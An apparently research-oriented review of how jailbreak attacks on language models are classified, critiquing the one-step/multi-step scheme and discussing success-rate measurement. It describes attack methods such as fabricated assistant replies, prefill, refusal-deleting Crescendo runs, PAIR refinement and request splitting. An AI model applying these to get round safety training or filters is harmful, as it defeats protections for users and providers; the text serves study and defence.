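# Classifying jailbreak attacks on language models: one-step, multi-step and external-assistance attacks

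## What a jailbreak is and what a classifier needs to know about it

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a language model to produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent. The methods vary widely. A user might put a request into a cipher, present it as fiction, approach a forbidden subject over a long conversation, or run a program that rewrites the request hundreds of times until some version works. Researchers began sorting jailbreaks into classes in 2023. *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposed one of the simpler schemes, which divides them into one-step and multi-step attacks. Applying this scheme, or checking someone else's use of it, requires some knowledge of what a model receives during a conversation and what researchers count when they report that an attack works.

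### How a conversation reaches the model

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and computes a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. Training makes the model behave like a conversation partner. Anthropic states in its API reference that it trains its Claude models on alternating user and assistant turns. The caller supplies the earlier turns and the model generates the next message.

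The model stores nothing between requests. Users of a chat website don't notice this because the site's software saves the transcript and sends it with each new message, but developers who use the model through a programming interface (an API) see it directly. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as stateless by default, which means that the caller sends the full conversation history with every request. A user's fourth message therefore arrives with the three earlier messages and their replies.

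The assistant replies in that history may not have come from the model. Anthropic tells developers that they can write earlier assistant messages themselves, for example to show the model a few examples of the format it should use. An attacker can do the same to invent an exchange in which the model has already agreed to help. This technique, fabricated dialogue, makes it harder to count an attack's steps because the transcript contains several exchanges but the model has answered only once.

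Some interfaces can now store the conversation history. OpenAI's lets the caller send only the new message and an identifier, though the company still bills all the earlier tokens as input. Callers can still supply their own history instead. Older Claude models also let the caller write the opening words of the next reply, a technique called prefill, and then continued from there. Models after the Claude 4.5 generation reject prefill requests with an error, but they still accept invented replies earlier in the conversation. Anthropic signs blocks of the model's reasoning so that it can verify that Claude wrote them, but the documented format for ordinary reply text has no signature field.

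Whether a model refuses a request may depend on the opening words of its reply. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes experiments by Qi and colleagues on models released before 2025. In those models, safety behaviour was concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply, and forcing an affirmative beginning could weaken it. Ulurmak and Kurban warn against extending this finding to all other models.

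### Safety training and filters

Cui and colleagues describe three stages of training a chat model. Pre-training on a very large amount of text gives it general knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning on a smaller set of well-made examples teaches it to follow instructions. In the third stage, people rank several outputs for the same prompt, a second model learns from the rankings to score outputs, and reinforcement learning adjusts the chat model towards higher scores. Developers use the later stages to teach refusal as well as helpfulness. Refusal is therefore a learned tendency, and a request that looks unlike anything in the safety training may not trigger it.

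For this reason, developers add other protections around the model. An input filter checks the prompt before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the reply before it reaches the user. Both filters are often smaller models. Anthropic combines such filters with safety training, access controls and offline monitoring, which checks for misuse outside the live exchange.

Two deployments of the same model can therefore respond differently to the same attack, so a record of a jailbreak that names only the model omits part of what the attacker defeated. The layer an attack targets also matters. For example, Cui and colleagues describe obfuscation as a way of altering the terms that trigger input or output filters, and this may not affect the model's own tendency to refuse.

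### Jailbreaking and prompt injection

People often use "prompt injection" as a synonym for jailbreaking, and the software developer Simon Willison wrote a blog post to correct this (Willison (2024)). *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definitions. He defines prompt injection as an attack on an application built on a language model, which works by joining untrusted text to the developer's trusted instructions. He defines jailbreaking as an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into the model itself.

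Suppose an assistant summarises a user's email, and a stranger sends a message containing an instruction to forward the whole mailbox. If the assistant obeys, the stranger has hijacked the application. No safety rule about dangerous content had to fail, since forwarding mail is an ordinary task. The user is the victim here, whereas in a typical jailbreak the user is the attacker. An attack can also be both a hijacking and a jailbreak, as when hidden text on a web page gets a browsing assistant to write something its developer prohibits.

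Cui and colleagues instead describe prompt injection as inserting malicious text into a prompt, and jailbreaking as constructing an intricate scenario that conceals the intent. This distinction is hard to apply because it depends partly on how elaborate the prompt is, and a crude one-line prompt can also defeat a model's safety training. They also note that injected instructions can bypass safeguards. It is clearer to ask whether the attack defeated the application's instructions or the model's safety rules.

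### The harm and the technique

A description of a jailbreak contains two separate facts, what the attacker wanted and how they tried to get it. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) calls these the intent and the technique and treats them as orthogonal, meaning that one technique can serve many harms and one harm can be pursued through many techniques. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test suite from the engineering consortium MLCommons, makes the same distinction, using the terms "hazard" and "attack".

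Their results show why a classification of techniques should keep the technique separate from the type of harm requested. They sent 264 harmful requests to eight models with openly available weights, first as plain text and then in versions altered by eleven known single-prompt attacks. With the attacks, the share of unsafe replies rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crimes but fell slightly for sexual content, from 20.31% to 17.67%. A technique tested mainly on requests about violent crimes will therefore look much more powerful than the same technique tested mainly on requests for sexual content.

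### Counting successes

The target model is the one whose safeguards the attack is meant to bypass. Some attacks also use an attacker model, a second model that writes, rewrites or chooses the inputs. A turn is one user message and the target model's actual reply to it, so an invented reply in the history does not count as part of a turn. A session is one continuous conversation in which the target model can see the earlier turns.

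A judge then has to decide whether the attack worked. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out the procedure formally. An attack transforms a harmful request $P$ into a new prompt $P'$, the target returns a response $R$, and a judge $J(R;P)$ gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. The judge may be a person, a simple search for refusal phrases, or another language model. It compares the response with the original request because the altered prompt may look innocent. The attack success rate is the share of ones, and its meaning depends heavily on the denominator.

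If a researcher sends each of 100 harmful requests ten times, always in a fresh session, and the judge counts 100 of the 1,000 attempts as successes, the success rate per attempt is 10%. The success rate per request is the share of requests that succeed at least once in ten attempts, and it depends on how the 100 successes are distributed across the requests.

| How the 100 successes fall | Rate per attempt | Rate per request |
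|---|---|---|
| Ten requests succeed on all ten tries, 90 never do | 10% | 10% |
| Ten requests succeed six times each, 40 succeed once, 50 never do | 10% | 50% |
| Every request succeeds exactly once | 10% | 100% |

If each try has an independent chance $p$ of success, a request succeeds at least once in $K$ tries with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. With a 10% chance per try, the expected rate per request over ten tries is $1-(1-0.1)^{10}$, or about 65%. Real attempts are rarely independent. Ulurmak and Kurban note that near-duplicate prompts, independently sampled variations and adaptive attacks produce different curves, and they recommend that testers set the number of attempts in advance and report the success rates per try and per request.

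Some published comparisons have mixed success rates from single tries with success rates from repeated tries. Chouldechova and colleagues examine one in which an attack that only varies the model's sampling settings scored 89% on Llama 2 13B Chat, a model from 2023, while an attack that searches for a disruptive string to append to the prompt scored 31%. The 89% counted the best of 392 responses to each request, while the 31% counted a single response. With 392 independent tries, even a 1% chance per try gives at least one success 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests from another study to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak. They sampled 50 responses to each at a high randomness setting and got at least one success for 83% of the requests. The earlier study had reported 31% for single tries on that model. Some of the requests were hardly harmful,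 which inflates both numbers, but repeated sampling accounts for most of the difference.

The judge also adds uncertainty. Studies disagree about whether success means that the model did not refuse, that it made a real attempt to answer, or that it delivered what the attacker wanted. Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce published success rates, partly for this reason. Their own automated judge labelled 16.4% of unsafe responses safe and 37.9% of safe ones unsafe when they checked it against human labels. A judge with those error rates would report at least 37.9% unsafe responses on any set, yet the benchmark's overall rate under attack was 18.65%. The error rates in the full run must therefore have differed from those in the human-labelled sample, and the sample's error rates cannot be used to correct the overall figure. The rate under attack also needs to be compared with a baseline.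 The same eight models gave unsafe replies to 11.08% of the plain requests, so the attacks accounted for 7.57 percentage points of the 18.65%.

### What a taxonomy is for

The most immediate use of a taxonomy is to show what a set of tests leaves out. It can reveal, for example, that forty-five of the fifty attacks in a test suite are variations on role-play. Maple and colleagues complain that the designers of existing benchmarks chose attacks without a shared scheme that would allow this check. Companies and researchers who record incidents also need common labels to tell whether two reports describe the same kind of event. People who design defences want to know which attacks a given protection should stop. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) offers some evidence that a taxonomy helps with defence. In its tests, GPT-5 detected jailbreaks better when its instructions included a taxonomy of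 techniques, though any good list of techniques might have produced the same gain, however it was grouped.

Four tests help to decide whether a taxonomy is fit for such work. One is whether its definitions are clear enough for a coder (the person who assigns attacks to classes) to reach a decision from the facts of the attack. "Uses more than one turn" passes this test once "turn" has a fixed meaning, but "uses a sophisticated scenario" does not. Maple and colleagues similarly require explicit boundaries and rules that assign each attack deterministically.

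Coders who work separately should also agree, and the measure of their agreement should correct for chance. If 90% of attacks belong to one class, two coders who assign labels at random in that proportion will still agree 82% of the time, because $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$. Coders can also agree on a broad verdict but disagree about the reasons for it. When nine reviewers rated 40 model responses for Maple and colleagues, their reliability was 0.88 on whether a response was unsafe, but only 0.54 and 0.63 on the two component judgments behind that verdict. Those reviewers rated responses rather than attacks, but coders who classify attacks can run into the same problem.

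A classification scheme should have a place for every attack, including attacks nobody had thought of when it was designed. The usual difficulty is attacks that combine techniques. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* observes that a single attack often mixes several basic techniques. The MLCommons taxonomy classifies each attack only by its dominant mechanism, which counts each attack once but leaves out anything else the attack contained.

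The hardest test of a classification is whether its classes predict anything beyond their own definitions. Even a scheme that covers every attack and that people apply consistently can fail this test. If jailbreaks are classified by number of steps, that number should help predict which attacks succeed against a given target, which safeguards stop them, or how much of a conversation a monitor has to see to catch them.

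## The one-step and multi-step scheme as published

The one-step and multi-step scheme takes up two paragraphs and part of a table in a broader survey by Cui and colleagues. They sort the risks of a whole language model system by the component in which each one arises, so that an engineer who meets a problem knows where to look for a fix. They divide the system into four modules. The input module receives and filters prompts, the language model module contains the model and its training data, the toolchain module covers software, hardware and external tools, and the output module checks replies before users see them. Across these modules they list 12 risks and 44 narrower topics.

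### Where jailbreaks sit in the larger taxonomy

Two of the 12 risks belong to the input module. Not-suitable-for-work prompts are requests on unsafe subjects. Adversarial prompts are engineered to get behaviour the developer doesn't want, and they usually show a clear intention to attack. Cui and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that refuses a direct question about making an undetectable poison but might answer if the attacker hid the question inside a conversation. Asking the question outright isn't a jailbreak attempt in their sense, even if the model answers.

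The survey divides adversarial prompts into prompt injection and jailbreaking. Prompt injection is either goal hijacking, which replaces the task a developer gave the model, or prompt leaking, which gets the model to reveal its hidden instructions. The survey splits jailbreaking into one-step and multi-step attacks.

Some attacks closely related to jailbreaks appear elsewhere in the taxonomy. Cui and colleagues list evasion attacks, which make small changes to an input to shift the model's prediction, under the language model module. Attackers can find those changes by substituting words or by using the model's gradients, which measure how its output responds to changes in the input. The same part of the survey also lists attacks that use a language model to construct adversarial samples. A coder could therefore justify placing a jailbreak written by another model in either the input module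 or the language model module.

The taxonomy's categories can overlap because its purpose is to find components that need attention. Cui and colleagues assign a single privacy leak to the input, language model and toolchain modules, since a developer might need to repair all three. However, someone using the taxonomy to count incidents would count that leak more than once.

### The two families and their five subclasses

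Cui and colleagues write that one-step jailbreaks "commonly involve direct modifications to the prompt itself", such as a role-play or an added description. Multi-step jailbreaks construct a scenario "during a series of conversations with the LLM" and usually lead the model towards harmful content in stages. The words "commonly" and "usually" mean that these features are typical rather than required, so a coder could still assign an attack to a family if it lacks one of them.

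The phrase "a series of conversations" is also ambiguous. It could mean several turns in one session or, more literally, several sessions. The first reading fits the passage better because the survey goes on to describe "multiple rounds of conversation" between a user and ChatGPT.

The table below gives the whole jailbreak branch, with the survey's own examples in description only.

| Family | Subclass | What the attacker does | Published example |
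|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | Role-playing | Gives the model a persona or a part to play | In a film script, an apprentice burglar asks a master how to break into a house, and the model has to supply the master's line |
| One-step | Integration | Adds harmless material to the request, or splits the request and has the model reassemble it | The model joins two fragments of a request for an antisemitic post, then answers as an imaginary system without filters |
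| One-step | Obfuscation | Disguises words that might trigger a filter | A sentence about stealing from a bank, written in a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed distance |
| Multi-step | Request contextualizing | Divides the request over several rounds of conversation | The prompt sets up a persona with a special developer mode, asks for a named person's contact details and allows the model to guess |
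| Multi-step | External assistance | Builds the prompt with the help of an outside model or interface | A second model rewords an existing jailbreak prompt, and the new wording becomes the input |

Cui and colleagues describe role-playing as simple and efficient compared with techniques that require specialist knowledge. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023), an early study of prompts written for ChatGPT, found that "pretending" was the most common of its three types and similarly suggested that complex prompts were rarer because they required more expertise. One of the rare prompts set up a scenario in one language and obtained the forbidden answer in another through translation, so the attacker had to know both. That study also let a prompt belong to several types, whereas Cui and colleagues place each of their examples under one subclass and give no rule for prompts that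 fit two.

Integration is a looser group. Its definition refers to benign information that hides the purpose of an attack. Prefix integration fits this exactly, because the attacker puts an innocuous opening before the request to make the model less likely to reject it. Code integration expresses the instructions as if the model were a computer executing a program, and payload splitting divides the request into pieces. Neither of these two methods has to add anything benign, so someone classifying attacks by the definition alone might leave both out, although the survey lists them under integration and uses one of them as its example.

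The definition of obfuscation has a similar problem. It covers typos and synonyms for terms that trigger filters, but the example enciphers an entire sentence. The listed methods include Morse code, leetspeak (which replaces letters with numbers or symbols of similar shape) and token smuggling (which breaks sensitive words into fragments). Cui and colleagues wrongly describe Pig Latin as replacing words with synonyms, when it actually rearranges the letters of a word. The examples are a better guide here than the definition. Obfuscation changes how the request is written, whether the change affects one word or all of them.

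The survey presents request contextualizing as an application of chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to solve a problem through intermediate steps. That category comes from an attack by Li and colleagues that extracted personal information from ChatGPT. The external assistance category comes from JAILBREAKER, an attack framework that its developers later renamed MASTERKEY. Cui and colleagues compare it with SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a website's input fields.

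### Weak points in the multi-step family

The one-step family has much more support than the multi-step family. Its paragraph cites fifteen works, while the multi-step paragraph cites one attack paper for each subclass and a paper on chain-of-thought prompting that isn't about attacks.

The external-assistance class has only one known member, JAILBREAKER, which makes it hard to decide whether another attack belongs there. As Cui and colleagues describe it, JAILBREAKER uses an outside model, writes prompts automatically and begins by working out the defences of the chatbot it attacks. Any of these features could be what makes it a case of external assistance. The definition mentions only help from "external interfaces or models", which is broad enough to include a person who asks another chatbot to polish one sentence. Request contextualizing is also hard to apply, because its name suggests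 that context is the essential feature while its description emphasises dividing the request into rounds. The published example doesn't show which feature is essential, because it appears in the table as a single input.

External assistance also fits badly under the multi-step family. The family is defined by the conversation between the attacker and the target model, whereas external assistance is defined by how the attacker builds a prompt, which can happen before the target receives anything. In the published example, the exchange is with the outside model, and the target needs to receive only the finished prompt. The example therefore meets the definition of external assistance but not that of the multi-step family.

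Counting steps in the attacker's work instead of turns with the target might fix the scheme, but it would remove a standard example from the one-step family. Rewriting a prompt and then sending it would count as two steps, but so would enciphering a sentence and then sending it, and Cui and colleagues classify the cipher as one-step.

The survey's chapter on defences doesn't use the jailbreak classes, so it doesn't help to settle what they mean. For the input module, Cui and colleagues describe two approaches. Defensive prompt design adds safety instructions, changes the order of the developer's text and the user's text, or marks off the user's text with a special format. Malicious prompt detection uses lists of blocked or allowed words, or a classifier trained to recognise harmful prompts. They recommend neither for a particular kind of jailbreak, and they describe no input-module defence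 designed to follow a request across several turns. An engineer can use the taxonomy to identify the input module as the place to add a defence, but can't use its jailbreak classes to choose which one.

### The entry in the MIT AI Risk Repository

The scheme reached a wider audience through the MIT AI Risk Repository. The repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* describes a public collection of more than 1,700 risks drawn from 74 existing frameworks, in which each entry links to its source with quotations and page numbers. The framework of Cui and colleagues was the second to be included. The repository's page on it, dated September 2024, lists the 12 risks but not the jailbreak classes. The page also attributes not-suitable-for-work prompts to "a benign user", a condition missing from the survey's own definition, so an undisguised request for harmful content made with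 bad intentions would fit only the survey's definition.

The jailbreak classes appear among the finer entries. PromptRiskDB's *Multi-step Jailbreaks*, a page on a separate website, reproduces the survey's paragraph on that family word for word, together with the repository's codes. The codes classify the risk as human-caused, intentional and post-deployment, and place it in the subdomain for security vulnerabilities and attacks on AI systems. The same codes would fit a typical one-step jailbreak, so they can't distinguish the families. Only the quoted text does, and it repeats the mismatch between external assistance and its parent class. It also keeps the survey's reference numbers for the two attack papers, which readers can't look up without the original bibliography.

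The repository's compilers collect risks from published frameworks and classify them by cause and domain. An entry records that the risk appeared in a framework and is not a test of the scheme. An organisation that builds its own list of risks from the repository may therefore adopt "multi-step jailbreak" as a category without noticing that the term includes attacks in which the target model answers only once.

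### What later surveys kept

Surveys of attacks written between 2024 and 2026 made little use of the scheme. The clearest case of adoption is *AI Agents Under Threat* (2024), a survey of security problems in AI agents, systems that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks with tools. It cites Cui and colleagues on methods of concealment, and its definition of one-step jailbreaks follows theirs closely. But it first divides jailbreaks into those that people design by hand and those that software generates, and it uses the one-step and multi-step classes only for those designed by hand.

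This change removes the main inconsistency in the original. JAILBREAKER, the only example of external assistance, moves to the automated side with other programs that generate jailbreak prompts. The privacy attack by Li and colleagues remains a multi-step jailbreak. The survey drops the names of both multi-step subclasses. It also treats obfuscation as a set of techniques for manual attacks in general, whereas Cui and colleagues had confined it to one-step attacks.

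*Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (2024) similarly divides attacks into three groups: simple changes to the input, automated optimisation, and sophisticated multi-step approaches. *Navigating the Risks* (2024), another survey of agents, has four types: manual design, automated optimisation, exploit-based attacks, and manipulation of the model's parameters. It treats interaction over several rounds as one of five features that shape jailbreaks of agents, so an attack of any type could involve several rounds.

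Other surveys classify attacks by different criteria. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) sorts 17 attacks by whether they alter the original question and, if so, how the attacker produces the altered version. Das, Amini and Wu (2024), in *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models*, use the three types from the early ChatGPT study: pretending, shifting the model's attention to another task, and claiming a higher level of privilege. They discuss both of the attacks that Cui and colleagues classed as multi-step, but do not group them together.

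Mao, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents*, classify attacks by the stage and level at which they affect a model, and by how much of its internal workings the attacker can see. (This is Tiehan Cui, not the Tianyu Cui of the 2024 survey.) Their "jailbreak chain" leads a model towards a forbidden subject through progressive questions, which is close to request contextualizing. Their "prompt rewrite" covers both indirect questioning and frameworks that revise a failed prompt until it works, so it overlaps with both of the older subclasses. They cite some of the same attacks under both headings, because one heading is part of their classification by stage and the other is part of their classification by level.

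The most detailed alternative comes from Zhou, Sun and Meng's *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, which examines 43 attack methods. They cite Cui and colleagues only in passing, on allocating resources to different risks. Two of their attributes separate what the older scheme combined. One records whether an attack sends a single query, refines its queries in sequence or sends several in parallel. The other records whether a language model writes the prompts, evaluates the results or does both. Of the 14 attacks their table lists solely as one-shot, seven, including MASTERKEY, use a language model in at least one of those roles. Some attacks in this collection therefore use help from another model but send only a single query, which is a good reason not to make such help a branch of the multi-step family. Their "iterative" category also differs from "multi-turn", since an attacker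 can refine a prompt over many attempts and start a new session for each.

Surveys from 2026 still record the two properties separately. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026; SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge") lists seven types of attack, one of which uses several rounds of dialogue. Separate columns show whether an attack needs feedback from the target and whether it needs a language model to write prompts. *SoK: Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks* (2026) covers only multi-turn attacks. It lists auxiliary models among the properties of each method because dependence on another model affects whether researchers can reproduce an attack and how they should interpret tests of a defence.

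None of these surveys keeps request contextualizing and external assistance as sibling classes. Low uptake alone is weak evidence against the scheme, because researchers have an incentive to present their own taxonomy in a survey, and several of these surveys advertise theirs as novel. Surveys with quite different aims repeatedly separate the length of the interaction from the method of producing the prompt, even though they agree on little else, and this is more informative than the low uptake.

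Known attacks also now extend beyond those that Cui and colleagues classified. *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (2026), which searched the literature up to August 2026, classifies 116 distinct attacks, some directed at a model and others at the agent built around it. Cui and colleagues' scheme, from January 2024, describes someone entering prompts into a chatbot. It has no jailbreak subclass for attacks that work through an agent's stored memory or tools. The survey classifies the closest entry, instructions hidden in retrieved web pages, as prompt injection.

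## Deciding whether an attack has one step or several

To sort attacks by their number of steps, a coder has to know what to count, and Cui and colleagues don't say. Researchers who describe attacks as having one step or several have counted at least five things:

- the messages in the transcript that the target model reads before it writes its last reply, whoever wrote them
- the real replies in that conversation, meaning those the target wrote itself, including the last one
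- the queries that the attacker sends to the target, including any that the attacker later discards
- the sessions over which the attacker spreads those queries
- the stages of preparation that the attacker completes before sending anything to the target

These numbers rarely cause confusion in an ordinary chat. Someone who asks three questions sends three queries in one session and gets three real replies, and the model reads five messages before it writes its last reply. But an attacker can change one number without changing the others, for example by inventing replies, deleting refusals or opening a new session for every attempt.

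### The founding example of request contextualizing

The request contextualizing class is based on an attack in *Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT* (2023), in which Li, Guo and colleagues tried to make ChatGPT disclose the email addresses and phone numbers of named people. They used the March 2023 version of gpt-3.5-turbo. Many of the names came from a public collection of about half a million emails from the energy company Enron, and the researchers thought ChatGPT had probably been trained on these emails. They asked about 88 people who appeared in the emails frequently and had Enron addresses, and 100 who appeared infrequently and had non-Enron addresses.

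They compared three prompts. The direct prompt asked for the address. For the baseline, which they called the jailbreaking prompt, they sent ChatGPT a widely shared text that assigns it an unrestricted persona, then submitted that text, ChatGPT's reply and the direct question together. The multi-step jailbreaking prompt used the same persona text, but they wrote ChatGPT's part themselves, as a reply acknowledging that the persona was active. They also added a sentence to the final question encouraging the model to guess if it didn't know the address or had ethical objections.

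The multi-step prompt is therefore a single request containing three utterances, one of them a fabricated reply, and ChatGPT answers it once. The baseline also contains three utterances, but ChatGPT wrote the middle one, so it replies twice in total. If each real reply counts as a step, the "multi-step" prompt has fewer steps than the baseline it was meant to improve on.

Li and colleagues also tried two ways of choosing among five sampled answers to the multi-step prompt. Majority voting takes the most frequent address. The multiple-choice variant lists the candidates in a new prompt and asks ChatGPT to pick one.

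| Prompt | Correct, of 88 frequent | Correct address in at least one of five samples, frequent | Correct, of 100 infrequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | 8% | 0 |
| Baseline with a real reply | 26 | 61% | 0 |
| Multi-step with a fabricated reply | 37 | 80% | 0 |
| Multi-step and multiple choice | 51 | 78% | 0 |
| Multi-step and majority voting | 52 | 78% | 0 |

The increase from 26 to 37 can't be due to a longer conversation, since both prompts have the same number of messages. It could come from the fabricated acknowledgement, which may have been more compliant than ChatGPT's own reply, or from the invitation to guess. Li and colleagues didn't test these two changes separately on these addresses.

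Majority voting added 15 correct addresses, more than the 11 gained by moving from the baseline to the multi-step prompt, and it required no further conversation. The multiple-choice variant adds a query whose content depends on ChatGPT's earlier answers, but it did no better than majority voting.

The results also depend on what counts as success. With the multi-step prompt, ChatGPT produced something in the form of an email address for 97 of the 100 infrequent names, but none of those addresses was correct. A judge that only looked for refusals would still record an almost perfect attack. Even the correct Enron addresses may not have come from memory. Li and colleagues point out that most of them combine first name, last name and company domain, a pattern that a model can fill in without having memorised the address.

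### What a fabricated reply changes

Later papers give conflicting descriptions of this attack. Srivastav and Zhang (2025), in *Safe in Isolation, Dangerous Together*, list it among multi-turn jailbreaks and write that it "leverages multi-turn interactions". Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, group it with attacks that add context to a query and say it places fabricated interactions in the history. The second description matches the procedure. The attack's original name probably encouraged the multi-turn reading. The table in Cui and colleagues' survey may have done so too, since it runs the persona text and the acknowledgement together as one input without showing who wrote which part.

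The attack can still reasonably be called multi-step. An invented reply in the usual format looks like one the target model wrote. If the attack works because models tend to stay consistent with earlier replies that appear to be their own, it may not matter much who wrote them. A researcher studying that weakness therefore has good reason to count messages when classifying the attack.

Counting real replies works better for most other purposes. An attacker who writes the whole dialogue in advance uses only one query and can't adjust the dialogue when the target resists. The provider also receives the whole attack in one request, so a monitor that reads the entire request can examine all of it. A filter that checks only the newest user message would process a question about someone's email address and miss the persona text before it.

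*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) points out that an attacker can fabricate a model's reply through a programming interface but not through a web interface, where users can only write the next message. Li and colleagues used the programming interface. On a chat website, an attacker would have to send the persona text and wait for the model's real answer, which would make the attack similar to Li and colleagues' baseline.

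*Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025) describes attackers who imitate the markers that separate turns inside a single user message. A chat website then records one message while the model may read several, so the number of messages can depend on whether someone counts what the website recorded or what the model read.

### Attacks that build on real replies

Crescendo, introduced by Russinovich and colleagues, is multi-turn by any usual definition. The attacker starts with a general question about a subject and then repeatedly asks the target to expand or rework something it has just written. Because each message can refer to the previous reply, the attacker rarely has to name the forbidden material.

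Russinovich and colleagues examined how this works in a small experiment on Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model. They wanted the model to write a paragraph containing a particular swear word. They first asked for a short history of English profanity, then for a short history of that word, and finally for a paragraph using "it". They estimated compliance from the probability that the reply would open with "Sure" rather than "I", which usually began a refusal in this model.

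The second question had a 36.2% chance of compliance alone and 99.99% after the first. The final request had a 99.9% chance after both earlier questions but only 17.3% without the first. When the final request named the word explicitly instead of saying "it", the chance fell below 1%, even after both earlier questions. This is one example on one model, and the opening of a reply imperfectly predicts the rest. In this case, though, the earlier exchanges were necessary, and the attacker gained by referring to the target's own text.

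The automated version of Crescendo uses GPT-4 as the attacker model, which reads the target's latest reply and writes the next question. If the target refuses, the program deletes the refused question from the target's history, keeps it in the attacker model's log, and tries another. If the attacker sends six questions and the target refuses two, the final transcript shows only four questions and four replies. Counting steps from saved transcripts will therefore underestimate how many attempts the attack needed.

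The published limits are ambiguous in the same way. Russinovich and colleagues allow ten rounds and ten deletions in a run. In their published algorithm, a refused question uses up a round, so a run can send at most ten queries. But they also tested a setting with ten turns and twenty deletions, which makes sense only if refused questions don't use up rounds. On that reading, a standard run could send twenty queries. They repeated the procedure ten times for each task, which multiplies the number of queries and sessions.

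A method designed for multiple turns can also succeed in one. Russinovich and colleagues report the smallest number of turns that automated Crescendo needed for each of 15 tasks on five models. In 13 of the 75 task-model combinations, that number was one. A coder therefore has to decide whether to classify the method or the individual run, since the two can fall into different classes.

An attack's extra turns may contribute nothing. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) studies this by keeping the later queries fixed and measuring how much of the earlier query history can be removed.

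*GRAF* (2025) presents a mixed case. The attacker sends real queries to the target but edits its replies before adding them to the conversation history. An attacker model removes the target's safety warnings and rewrites the rest with a new introduction and summary. If the target still refuses a question after the attacker has refined it, the attacker drops that exchange. This is a multi-turn attack because the target answers more than once, but the conversation it reads later is partly fabricated, which a record of only the number of turns would not show.

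### Many queries without a conversation

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) shows why queries and turns need separate counts. An attacker model writes a jailbreak prompt, reads the target's reply, revises the prompt and tries again, often about twenty times. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) explains that the attacker model uses the full history of attempts, while the target answers each prompt without any history. An attack with twenty queries therefore consists of twenty separate one-turn conversations with the target.

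Researchers classify PAIR differently. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) uses it as a single-turn baseline, although its version queries the target up to five times, and notes that the target never sees the attack history. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) lists it under multi-turn attacks and treats each refinement as a step in an adversarial conversation. The papers agree on how PAIR works and differ only on whether each refinement counts as a turn. Anyone comparing the success rates of single-turn and multi-turn attacks needs to check which group includes PAIR.

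Srivastav and Zhang's attack spreads its queries over separate sessions, with the same model playing three roles. As decomposer, the model splits a harmful request into innocuous sub-questions. It then answers each sub-question in isolation and, as combiner, puts the answers together. Five sub-questions can therefore require seven calls to the model, one to split the request, five to answer the sub-questions and one to combine the answers. Srivastav and Zhang call the attack multi-turn, but no session has to contain more than one exchange, because software coordinates the sessions by passing text between them.

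The number of steps is well defined only once the coder has chosen which harmful goal to count towards. In *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) break a model with a single prompt and then ask further harmful questions in the same session. If the goal is an answer to the first question, the attack succeeds in one turn and the later turns are extra. If the goal is an answer to a follow-up question, the attack takes at least two turns, and the model's real first reply contributes to the second success.

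### A series of prompts in one query

*SequentialBreak* (Saiem, Shanto and colleagues, 2025) is a borderline case because it puts a series of prompts into one query, with a harmful prompt among harmless ones. The series might be a list of exam questions, an unfinished dialogue between two characters, or the levels of a game. The target works through the whole series in a single reply. Saiem and colleagues call the attack single-query and one-shot, and they present this as an advantage over PAIR and Crescendo, which need several queries.

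The attack resembles a conversation in that the model may already have answered several harmless items by the time it reaches the harmful one. Its own answers are then part of the context, as they are in Crescendo. However, the attacker can't read those answers and change the later prompts in response, because the model answers all the tasks in the message in a single reply.

SequentialBreak also shows that stages of preparation are a poor basis for classification, because preparation has no natural unit comparable to a reply. Saiem and colleagues divide their general procedure into six steps: generating a template, selecting one, choosing a harmful prompt, rewording it, inserting it and submitting the result. Only the last step involves the target. Their worked example of the exam-question version has five steps, leaves out template generation, and splits the last step into attacking the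 model and extracting the response. The same attack therefore has five stages of preparation in one description and three in the other.

### A formal loop and a rule of inclusion

The *SoK* on multi-turn jailbreaks, whose literature search ended in August 2026, offers a more precise basis for these decisions. It models an attack as a loop. The attacker has a harmful goal $T$, a strategy $\sigma_t$ at turn $t$, and a history $H_t$ of queries and replies. For a single conversation, each turn works as follows:

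$$\sigma_t \sim \mu(\cdot \mid \sigma_{t-1}, H_{t-1})$$

$$q_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid T, H_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$$

$$r_t \sim V(\cdot \mid q_t, H_{t-1})$$

$$H_t = H_{t-1} \cup \{(q_t, r_t)\}$$

The symbol $\sim$ means that the value on the left is drawn from the distribution on the right. The attacker first updates its strategy by the rule $\mu$, based on the conversation so far, and then writes a query $q_t$ by the policy $\pi$. The target model $V$ takes the query and the earlier history as input and produces a reply $r_t$. The query and reply are then added to the history. Finally, a judge $J$ scores an output $O_t$ from the history. In the simplest case, $O_t$ is the latest reply. The attack succeeds if $J(O_t, T) \geq \tau$ at some turn $t \leq N$, where $\tau$ is the threshold for success and $N$ is the maximum number of turns.

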